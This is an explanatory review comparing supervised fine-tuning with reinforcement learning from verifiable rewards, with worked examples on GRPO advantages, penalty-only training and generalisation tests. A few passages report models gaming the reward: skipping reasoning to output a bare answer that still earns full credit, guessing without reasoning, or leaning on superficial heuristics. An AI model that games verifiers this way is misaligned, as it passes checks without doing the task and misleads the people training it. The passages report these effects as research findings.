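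Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But in automatic tests, the imitators closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in the training data. This is good evidence that a model can learn to sound right without being right. It is weaker evidence about whether fine-tuned models can tell right answers from plausible wrong ones, because a model that lacks a fact will get it wrong whatever the training objective.

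In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small Meta model, OPT-350M, on the preferred response from each of many pairs, and tracked the probability of the wrong answer, the response that human raters had rejected. The rejected responses became more likely along with the preferred ones, although the model never trained on them.

That result is limited evidence that SFT fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. A rejected response is one that somebody liked less, and it may not contain an error. Both responses also share a topic and a format, so learning either feature makes both responses more likely. If SFT raised the probability of 23 from 0.05 to 0.30 on the prime-number prompt and that of 27 from 0.05 to 0.10, the near-miss would be twice as likely as before, but the model would separate the two answers better, because 23 would now be three times as likely as 27.

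Ren and Sutherland tracked several kinds of response during SFT, in work included in Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. They found that the model also became more likely to give the correct answer to one training question in reply to other questions. They suggest that this causes one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers with facts that belong to a different question.

### One adapter for right answers, one for wrong

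In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) measured how much a model gains from seeing wrong answers. They used the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. One question asks which substance is a compound and offers sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water. The correct answer is table salt, while salt water is plausible but wrong.

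The study trained two sets of LoRA parameters, called adapters, on top of the open model Mistral-7B. The positive adapter was trained on 6,615 questions, each paired with its correct answer, and the negative adapter on the same questions, each paired with a random wrong option. Neither adapter saw the list of options. Both were trained by minimising cross-entropy, so the negative adapter is the product of ordinary SFT on wrong answers.

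On 1,172 test questions, the SFT model picked the option to which the positive adapter gave the highest log-likelihood per character. The combined model, called Likra (for "likelihood ratio"), scored an answer $a$ to question $q$ by the difference between the two adapters:

$$s(q,a)=\log \pi_{+}(a\mid q)-\log \pi_{-}(a\mid q)$$

Suppose that on the prime-number prompt the positive adapter gives 27 a probability of 0.40 and 23 a probability of 0.30, so by itself it picks 27. If the negative adapter gives 27 a probability of 0.50 and 23 only 0.05, the scores are −0.22 for 27 and 1.79 for 23, and the combined model picks 23.

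Hamdan and Yuret repeated the experiment with two other models and with HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best continuation of a short description.

| Model | ARC: base → SFT → Likra | HellaSwag: base → SFT → Likra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 60.0% → 66.3% → 81.2% | 83.2% → 84.7% → 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 63.7% → 64.1% → 80.6% | 84.6% → 83.6% → 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2% → 54.9% → 73.2% | 73.1% → 72.5% → 90.7% |

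Most of the gain on ARC came in one early jump, when going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points in only eight more updates. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Likra trained on twice as many examples in total, but this does not explain its lead, because the learning curve was much the same when the untrained base model replaced the positive adapter.

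Accuracy was also higher when the wrong answers were more plausible. In one variant, the negative adapter learned wrong answers taken from other ARC questions, such as "reduce the energy requirements" for the question about compounds. In another, it learned answers from a different benchmark, such as "is playing the piano". Even these unrelated answers raised accuracy to about 70%, compared with 66% for SFT alone.

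The measurement most relevant to the complaint about SFT is the likelihood of different replies to test questions. Training on correct answers made correct answers more likely and unrelated text less likely, but hardly lowered the likelihood of the most plausible wrong option. The negative adapter made wrong options much more likely and correct ones less likely, even though it was never trained on a correct answer.

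### What the ratio contributes

Likra differs from the SFT model in both its training data and its scoring rule. If the two adapters were perfect models of right and wrong answers, Bayes' theorem would give

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid q,a)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid q,a)}=\frac{\pi_+(a\mid q)}{\pi_-(a\mid q)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{right}\mid q)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid q)}$$

The last factor is the same for every option, so the option with the highest ratio is most likely to be right. The positive adapter alone estimates how typical an answer is of the correct answers to such a question. Common wording raises that score whether or not the answer is right, and the ratio cancels much of this effect.

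The variant with unrelated text gives a rough idea of how much the scoring rule contributes. An adapter trained on text about piano playing has learned nothing about which science answers are wrong, yet the ratio still scored about four points higher than SFT. The other 11 points or so required wrong answers about the subject. A cleaner control would divide the positive adapter's probability by the base model's, which requires no wrong answers.

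Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the base model already contained the knowledge needed to answer correctly, since training on a few hundred wrong answers could not have added the missing science. That is plausible, but the negative adapter may also have learned how test writers phrase wrong options. The HellaSwag result is especially open to this explanation, because a language model wrote the benchmark's wrong endings and an adapter could learn to recognise machine-written text. The method also scores supplied options, and Hamdan and Yuret note that generating text with two adapters is hard. The experiment therefore shows a gain in ranking, but leaves open whether a model would generate fewer plausible wrong answers.

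Even with these limits, the experiment locates the fault more precisely. Both sides of the comparison used cross-entropy loss, and the improvement came from labelled wrong answers and a rule for using them. Reinforcement learning is one of several such rules.

### Failures on the training data itself

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested models on their own training examples. Once the training loss had settled, they turned each demonstration into a multiple-choice question, with the original response as the right option and plausible but wrong alternatives. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose correctly in fewer than 20% of repeated runs, which means never when there are five runs. On average across ten datasets, 15.3% of the examples were unlearned.

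By that criterion, a model guessing among four options would fail on 24% of examples, so some of the 15.3% could be bad luck. However, Xue and colleagues report that the same examples failed with different random seeds, which guessing would not produce. The models were also trained to write responses but tested on recognising them, and a model may be able to do one without the other. The loss is also not the only possible cause of the failures. Xue and colleagues identify five causes, including facts missing from the base model, demonstrations that contradict each other, and later examples overwriting earlier ones.

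### Demonstrations with wrong content

If SFT teaches only form, demonstrations with wrong content should work nearly as well as correct ones. Several experiments seem to show that they do, and a survey by Yu and colleagues cites them as evidence that SFT mainly changes how a model behaves.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length and often backtracks. They then damaged the solutions in various ways and trained again from the start. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, used only ten demonstrations and a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks in the first study and five in the second, so they can be compared only within a column.

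| Demonstrations | Li and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 54.2 | 37.8 |
| Correct | 66.3 | 64.0 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | – |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 | – |
| Garbled characters | – | 51.6 |
| Reasoning that does not match the solution | – | 46.7 |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1 | 52.4 |
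| Steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5 | – |
| Final answer only | – | 8.3 |

(Li and colleagues print 56.7 as the starting model's average, but its four scores average 54.2, which matches the figure in their text.)

Training on wrong final answers lowered scores by at most 3.2 points in both studies. Disrupting the order of the steps lowered them more. After training on shuffled solutions in the first study, over 92% of responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Correct answers did not make up for missing steps, since training on ten correct answers without any reasoning nearly destroyed the ability of the model in the second study.

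The conclusion that content hardly matters is still too strong. A long solution can reach a wrong answer through a single bad step, so most of what the model learned from the "wrong" solutions may have been right. The solutions with randomized digits also kept more of their content than it appears. When 70% of digits are replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9, the original survives in 30% of places and is restored by chance in another 7%, while each of the other nine digits appears 7% of the time. The correct digit is therefore still about five times as common as any other, and a model that learns these frequencies and picks the most likely digit will pick the right one. When every digit was replaced, all ten were equally common, and accuracy fell to 2.7%.

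The result with ten examples also depends on the starting model. In a comparison over six benchmarks, ten correct demonstrations raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 34.5% to 57.3%, but DeepSeek-Math-7B only from 9.9% to 10.2% and Mistral-7B from 3.7% to 3.9%. More data did not help the Qwen model, whose average over four benchmarks was 65.3% with ten examples from each source and at most 64.2% with larger sets of up to 2,500. Ten examples can teach a model little mathematics, so Yang and colleagues are probably right that the Qwen model learned to present solutions it could already work out.

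Systematic errors have a very different effect. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, collected mistakes that a small model, OLMo-2-1B, made on GSM8K and sorted them into six types, such as using the wrong operator or forgetting a step. They then used a program to damage the training solutions with errors of one type. A third of the damaged solutions had wrong reasoning that led to a wrong final answer, a third had wrong reasoning but the correct final answer, and a third had correct reasoning but a wrong final answer. As the share of damaged solutions rose from zero to 100%, accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, counting a problem as solved if either of two samples was right. An error in the first equation did more harm than one in the last.

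Part of that fall comes from how the test works. The version with correct reasoning and a wrong final answer lowered accuracy the most, because a model that learns to end a good solution with a wrong number gets no credit for the solution. The version with wrong reasoning and a correct final answer also lowered accuracy, but by less.

The studies differ in model size, number of examples and solution length, any of which could explain why damage mattered so much more in the last one. The type of error probably matters too. Random digits vary from one example to the next, so their effects on the model largely cancel. An operator that is always swapped follows a rule, and a model can lower its cross-entropy loss by learning that rule, just as it can by learning a correct one.

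These experiments support the claim that SFT teaches form rather than content only when the model already has the ability and the errors have no pattern. SFT can evidently teach content, since it taught OLMo-2-1B the wrong content. Something other than form may explain even the benefit of flawed demonstrations. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Chandra and colleagues in which solutions paraphrased by a language model worked better than human-written ones despite containing errors, perhaps because they were closer to what the student model would itself write.

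### When the target is a label

The case against SFT depends on there being many possible answers, of which the demonstration shows one. If the target is one of two labels, nothing is left over. If a model gives the right label a probability $p$ and puts all the rest on the wrong one, the wrong one gets

$$1-p = 1-e^{-\text{loss}}$$

With two possible labels, a cross-entropy loss of 0.2 means the model gives the wrong label a probability of 18%, and reducing the loss further requires reducing that probability. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for training classifiers, and when the prompt contains two candidate answers, it trains a model to judge between them.

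Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, compared supervised fine-tuning with RLVR. Their models read a research goal and descriptions of two methods, then predicted which method had scored better on a public benchmark. The 11,488 pairs of methods come from Papers with Code, a site that collected benchmark results, and no method appears in both the training set and the main test set. A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the better method with the descriptions in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

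One version of Qwen3-8B learned to output the label directly. Others learned to reason first, through RLVR with either DAPO or Dr. GRPO. The reward was +3 for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one, plus small amounts for the format. Some of these models first went through SFT on a small set of written explanations from either the original papers or GPT-5.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Main test (869 pairs) | Other fields (705 pairs) | Independent test (1,750 pairs) |
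| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| SFT on labels | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| DAPO only | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| SFT on explanations from papers, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| SFT on explanations from GPT-5, then DAPO | 68.9% | 41.1% | 56.5% |
| SFT on explanations from papers, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |

On the main test, SFT on labels beat every model trained with RLVR by at least four points. It also beat GPT-5, which scored 61.1% without training on the task. A model trained only by imitation can therefore learn to tell a better idea from a plausible but worse one, at least on pairs like those in its training data.

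Label training lost its lead on the other two tests, where the Dr. GRPO model came first. The Dr. GRPO model's 3.4-point lead on the 705 pairs from other fields is small enough to be chance, while its 4.1-point lead on the independent test is less likely to be. But two of the four RLVR models did worse than label training on the independent test, and judging RLVR by the best of the four overstates how well it did.

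The design also leaves the cause of the differences unclear. No model was trained with RLVR to give labels without reasoning, so the training method and the presence of reasoning changed together. However, the model trained with DAPO alone stopped writing reasoning partway through training, and the Dr. GRPO model's explanations shrank to remarks such as "more recent", although the descriptions of the ideas contained no dates.

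Hamdan and Yuret's positive adapter could have had the same advantage as the label-trained model if its training prompts had listed all the options and its target had been the letter of the correct one. Each training step would then have lowered the probability of the near-misses' letters. But this method requires someone to write the wrong options in advance, and a model answering an open question makes mistakes that no test writer anticipated.

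## How does an outcome reward make use of wrong answers?

In RLVR, the model produces its own wrong answers, so nobody has to write them in advance. Each rollout that fails the verifier is a labelled mistake, and usually a plausible one, because the model samples likely answers most often. Hamdan and Yuret found that models learn more from plausible errors than from random ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, for use as negative examples.

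### The expected update

The simplest form of RLVR, an old algorithm called REINFORCE, takes an SFT step on an answer $y$ that the model has sampled, but first multiplies the change in each logit $z_k$ by the reward minus a baseline $b$, such as the average reward:

$$\Delta z_k = \eta\,\big(r(y)-b\big)\big(\mathbf{1}[k=y]-\pi_k\big)$$

A sample that beats the baseline works like a demonstration, and one that falls short works like a demonstration in reverse. Averaged over everything the model might sample, the change is

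$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_k] = \eta\,\pi_k\,(r_k - J)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward for answer $k$ and $J$ is the expected reward. The baseline drops out, so it affects only how noisy the steps are. On the prime-number prompt $J$ is 0.5, and with a learning rate of 1 the expected update has this effect:

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Change in logit | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
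| A: 23 | 0.300 | 1 | +0.15 | 0.351 |
| B: 29 | 0.200 | 1 | +0.10 | 0.223 |
| C: 27 (near-miss) | 0.400 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.330 |
| D: "Tuesday" | 0.100 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.096 |

Both correct answers become more likely, including 29, which the SFT step had made less likely. The near-miss loses the most probability, and 23 replaces it as the most likely answer.

As with SFT, 27 falls furthest only because of its high probability. The reward determines whether an answer's probability rises or falls. If 27 and 29 swapped probabilities, RLVR would raise 29 by 0.12 and lower 27 by 0.14, whereas SFT would lower 29 the most.

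The factor $\pi_k$ also makes RLVR very slow to teach an answer that the model hardly ever produces. A correct answer with a probability of 0.001 gets an expected push of at most 0.001, while a single demonstration would give it a push of 0.999.

### Eight rollouts in GRPO

A real model can produce too many answers to average over, so the training program estimates the update from a few samples. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct.

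1. The verifier gives two rewards of 1 and six of 0, so the mean is 0.25.
2. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.75 for each correct rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one.
3. Dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$, gives +1.73 and −0.58. These numbers are the advantages.
4. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage as its weight. The update pushes up each token of the two correct solutions and pushes down each token of the six wrong ones.
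5. A clipping rule stops the push on a token once its probability has moved too far from its value at sampling, commonly by about 20%.

(Some versions, including the one in *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), use the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

The total weights on correct and wrong rollouts are always equal in size. With two correct and six wrong, 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 both come to about 3.46. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) derive the weights for any share $p$ of correct rollouts: $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for each correct one and $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for each wrong one. A single correct rollout among eight therefore gets a weight of 2.65.

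If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The verifier's marks then teach the model nothing, and only a penalty for drifting from the starting model, if there is one, still acts. The chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains both kinds is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is now the model's true chance of success. With eight rollouts, this is 99% for the prime-number prompt but only 8% for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out the uniform groups.

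The difficulty of the training problems should therefore matter, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that it does. In experiments with two Qwen2.5-Math models, problems of medium difficulty produced the largest gains, and problems that the base model had failed on all eight attempts produced the smallest. Training without the hard problems gave better results than training on the full set.

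### Training on penalties alone

With rewards of +1 and −1, the expected reward is the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one. A developer can train on either part alone, by only rewarding correct rollouts or only penalising wrong ones. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, raising one is the same as lowering the other. On the prime-number prompt, both methods have exactly the expected update in the table above.

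Individual steps differ, though. Rewarding a sampled 23 is the same as the SFT step on 23, so it lowers the probability of 29. Penalising a sampled 27 changes the logits by +0.30 for 23, +0.20 for 29, −0.60 for 27 and +0.10 for "Tuesday". Both primes become more likely, but so does "Tuesday", whose probability rises from 0.100 to 0.113. Once the model stops making mistakes, penalties cease, but rewards keep raising the probability of whichever correct answer is sampled. Over many steps, chance alone can push the probabilities of the other correct answers towards zero.

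In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the 7,500 MATH training problems and eight rollouts per problem. They compared the methods with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second model to estimate the baseline. The table gives percentages for two of their three benchmarks.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@16 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
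| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Penalties, plus rewards at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model trained only on penalties for wrong answers came within a point of GRPO on MATH with one attempt and beat it with many. Training only on rewards for correct answers improved pass@1, but with four or more attempts the model did worse than before training, an example of the lost coverage that critics of RLVR worry about. The AIME figures for 256 attempts deserve less weight because the test has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

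Zhu and colleagues also trained a second model, Qwen3-4B, with its "thinking" mode, which lets it reason at length, switched off. Rewards alone did not improve its pass@1 on MATH. Penalties alone raised it to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the model reaches with thinking on, so the model evidently had the ability already.

Zhu and colleagues explain the results by how a penalty redistributes probability. The probability a wrong token loses goes to the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model shifts toward its own next-best guesses. The push on a token is proportional to $1-\pi$, so tokens with a probability near 1 hardly change, which protects ordinary grammar. Training stops when the model no longer makes errors. Their account fits the single steps worked out above, and it shows that the method relies heavily on the model's second choice being good. They tested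 only Qwen models, which have strong mathematical training, and performance declined when they continued with penalties alone for hundreds of steps. Adding back the rewards for correct answers at one-tenth weight prevented the decline.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) have since found that penalties alone don't work on every model. They repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, with DAPO as the method that uses both rewards and penalties.

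- On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either sign alone raised the reward, but less than both together. Penalties alone matched DAPO at pass@32 without beating it.
- On Qwen3-8B-Base, penalties alone made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. Rewards alone taught the model to guess the answer without any reasoning.
- On a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, either sign alone did damage, and only the combination helped.

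The garbled text is the "Tuesday" problem on a larger scale: each penalty moves a little probability to everything else, and nothing moves it back towards correct answers. A milder version of the original finding still holds. Giving penalties more weight than rewards beat DAPO on all three models, by 0.8 to 1.2 points averaged over five benchmarks, although these gains are not much larger than the reported uncertainty.

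### Penalties on harmless tokens

A wrong solution may contain one bad step among hundreds of good tokens, and GRPO penalises every token equally. To measure the harm this does, Deng and colleagues reset the model for each question, made one GRPO update on eight rollouts, and checked how the log-likelihood of the correct rollouts had changed. It had barely risen for many questions and had fallen for some. When they removed the penalties on wrong rollouts, it usually rose much more. In the worst cases, the wrong rollouts were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format, so penalising them also lowered the likelihood of the correct solutions they resembled.

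But training without penalties lowered average accuracy by 1.3% compared with GRPO. The benefit of the penalties evidently outweighs the harm to some correct solutions. Deng and colleagues got better results by weakening the penalty only on the tokens that caused the harm.

Penalties do so little damage partly because a group contains both correct and wrong rollouts. Suppose all eight rollouts open with the same word, which the model gives a probability of 0.9. The two correct rollouts push its logit up by 2 × 1.73 × 0.1, the six wrong ones push it down by 6 × 0.58 × 0.1, and the total is zero. *SALT* (2026) proves that any gradient component shared by all rollouts cancels in this way.

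Later in a solution the rollouts have diverged, so the cancellation is only approximate. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) argues that enough of it remains to direct the update towards the tokens that matter. When training used only rewards, most of the increase in log-probability went to formatting and other template tokens, while under GRPO more of it went to nouns, verbs and conjunctions. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out that methods sampling one rollout per prompt have no group to provide the cancellation. Training on penalties alone also lacks it, which may be another reason why such training degrades.

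Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, approach the problem without a verifier or any answer key. The model first solves a problem and then writes an instruction that would induce flawed reasoning on it, such as to act as a careless reasoner. A frozen copy of the model reads the solution twice, with and without that instruction. Training penalises a token in proportion to

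$$G_t=\max\big(0,\;\pi_{\text{careless}}(y_t)-\pi_{\text{normal}}(y_t)\big)$$

If the instruction raises a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.80, the gate $G_t$ is 0.20. A comma with a probability of 0.99 with or without the instruction has a gate of zero, so it receives no penalty.

They needed the gate partly because the usual way to train a model away from a text, minimising $-\log(1-\pi)$, penalises likely tokens the most when it should penalise them the least. It pushes a token's logit down by $\pi$, which is 0.99 for the comma. An RLVR penalty with a weight of 1 would push it down by 0.01. They also bounded their penalty and kept the model near its starting point.

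After training on MATH problems without answers, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters improved by an average of 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points on seven mathematics benchmarks. So pushing a model away from bad reasoning can help even when the answers aren't checked. However, Pei and colleagues didn't compare their method with RLVR. They compared it with other methods that lack a verifier and with one that imitates a copy of the model that has seen the solution. They also ran their main tests with thinking switched off, so part of the gain may again come from the models recovering an ability they already had.

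### Few tokens change

If shared tokens mostly cancel, RLVR should change a model's next-token probabilities at few positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tested this on solutions written by RLVR-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, comparing the trained and base models' probabilities at each position. With DAPO, the probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions. With SimpleRL, which uses GRPO and keeps the model closer to the base model, they were nearly identical at more than 98%. A version trained with SFT differed from the base model at many more positions.

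These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the team compared only the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. A token whose probability rose from 0.75 to 0.99 would count as unchanged. But the team reports that changes were still sparse when it used estimates of the full distributions.

The team then tested whether the few changes explain the gain in accuracy. In forward cross-sampling, the base model writes the solution, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the two models disagree by more than a threshold. Reverse cross-sampling puts the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions. The counts below are averages per solution and leave out swaps that produced the same token.

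| Training and test | Trained model's tokens in base solutions | Accuracy | Base model's tokens in trained solutions | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
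| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

A mixture that uses the trained model wherever it and the base model disagree is nearly the trained model, so by design it should score about the same. The informative results are that so few swaps were enough, and that accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more of them, starting with the first few, with no single token being decisive. Most of the base model's substitutes also looked reasonable to a human reader, so it is hard to say what the trained model had learned at those positions.

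Training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. Where the two models disagreed, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. With DAPO, only about 5% of these first choices had a base probability below 0.01. The factor $\pi_k$ in the expected update predicts this pattern, because the model is rarely rewarded for tokens it rarely samples. The rare exceptions may still matter, and these figures don't show whether reordering can make new problems solvable.

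### Three differences from SFT

RLVR differs from SFT in three ways, and an experiment that simply compares the two methods changes all of them together.

1. **Own samples.** The training text comes from the model itself.
2. **Penalties for errors.** Training pushes down solutions that fail.
3. **Marks for the whole answer.** A finished solution gets one mark, whatever its wording or method, instead of a target for every token.

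The sparse changes, for example, could come from any of three features of the training. The model learns from its own samples, which already match its habits of phrasing, so there is less to change than with someone else's text. Rewards and penalties also cancel on the tokens that right and wrong answers share, and a reward for the whole answer does not favour one wording over another.

Training only on correct rollouts still uses the model's own samples and grades the whole answer, but it drops the penalties for wrong answers. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, this raised pass@1 on MATH by 10.9 points, compared with 13.1 for GRPO. Most of GRPO's gain with a single attempt therefore did not require penalties, although penalties alone would also have produced nearly all of it. Penalties made a distinct contribution when the model had many attempts.

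### What one mark leaves out

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a single wrong rollout cannot show which step failed. *InT* (2026) finds that wrong solutions often contain many correct steps before the first error. A penalty also doesn't show what the model should have written instead.

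More sampling helps locate errors. If solutions that contain a certain step fail more often than solutions that take another route from the same point, training will, on average, make that step less likely. But solutions can run to thousands of tokens, and a group of eight rollouts gives a very noisy estimate of each token's effect. *Cliff* (2026) instead uses a teacher model to find the first mistake and applies the penalty only from there on, so training depends on the teacher's judgement as well as the verifier's.

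More sampling does not help when bad reasoning leads to a right answer, because the verifier accepts the solution every time. In one example in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, the model answered a geometry problem with just "40", skipped the reasoning about angles, and got full reward. GRPO can amplify such luck because a correct answer gets the most weight when it is the only one among the samples. When the researchers trained a model on one hard problem at a time, some problems raised its accuracy on other problems, while others lowered it below the base model's. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) shows that longer solutions with correct final answers can also contain faulty tokens, which earn as much credit as the sound ones. Whether RLVR still favours sound reasoning overall depends on how much more often sound reasoning reaches the right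 answer than unsound reasoning does.

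## What counts as generalisation, and what distorts its measurement?

RLVR lowers the rate of wrong answers on its training prompts almost by definition, and SFT fits its demonstrations. The comparison therefore depends on prompts that neither trained on. Researchers call success on such prompts generalisation, but they use the word for at least five different tests, and a model can pass some and fail others.

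### Five kinds of test

The examples below assume a model trained on mathematics problems. The power question comes from MATH and the compound question from ARC; the other items are invented.

| Test | Example item | What a good score would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New problems of the same kind | How many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power? (Answer: 7) | The model can solve problems it has not seen |
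| Changed rules | Make 24 from the cards 1, 5, 6 and king. The king now counts as 13; in training it was 10 | The model applies the rule in the prompt |
| Changed surface form | A question about packing 48 apples into bags of 6 becomes one about 84 pears and bags of 7 | Success doesn't depend on familiar names and numbers |
| Transfer to another subject | Which is a compound: sodium, chlorine, table salt or salt water? | Training on mathematics helped with science |
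| Retention | Describe Paris in three sentences without using a comma | Training did not damage an existing skill |

One wrong answer to the card item shows that a model is still using the old rule. When the king counts as 10, (10 − 6) × (5 + 1) makes 24. A model that keeps to the old rule will give that answer, but it comes to 42 under the new rule, where the king counts as 13. A correct answer is (13 + 5 + 6) × 1.

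A model can score well on new problems of the kind it was trained on by using shortcuts. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) applied RLVR to two puzzles, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Scores rose, but often because training had reinforced superficial heuristics.

The best-known benchmark for changes of surface form is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with variable names and numbers, plus conditions that keep each question sensible, such as requiring the number of fruits to be a multiple of the bag size. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range of scores on the new versions, which may mean that the models had been trained on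 the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding an irrelevant clause, such as a remark that some of the pears are green, lowered scores by up to 65%.

The models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. The spread in scores between question sets was also weak evidence of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst, but a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would show a gap of about 18 points across 50 such sets by luck alone.

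Drops in score are also hard to compare between models that start from different scores. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 models after SFT and after the later stages of training, which include RLVR. At 32 billion parameters, the SFT model scored 8.4 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the GSM8K test set, and the RLVR model scored 4.3 points lower. At 7 billion, the drop was only 2.0 points for the SFT model and 8.5 for the RLVR model. But the 7-billion SFT model started at 17.8%, against 74.3% for the RLVR model, so its score had much less room to fall.

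### Retention and acquisition

Suppose a base model scores 60% on a science test. After training on mathematics, method A leaves it at 60% and method B at 52%. Method A preserved more of the model's ability, but there is no sign that it taught the model anything about science. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure this kind of retention rather than whether the model gained new abilities.

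The difference matters particularly for RLVR, which the Qwen Pilot Team found changes a model's probabilities at few positions. A method that changes little will tend to preserve old skills whether or not it teaches new ones.

A single accuracy figure can also mix the two. If a model newly solves 12 of 100 questions and newly fails 10, its score rises by two points, just as it would if the model had gained two and lost none. One training run can easily do both. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned InternLM2.5-20B on mathematics solutions, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 20.9% to 41.4%, while its score for following instructions fell from 51.1% to 46.9%. (GPQA has four options per question, so the base model did worse than guessing. Part of the gain probably came from learning to state an answer at all.)

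### Test questions in the pretraining data

A test measures generalisation to new problems only if the model hasn't already seen them, and pretraining data from the web can contain published test questions and their solutions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

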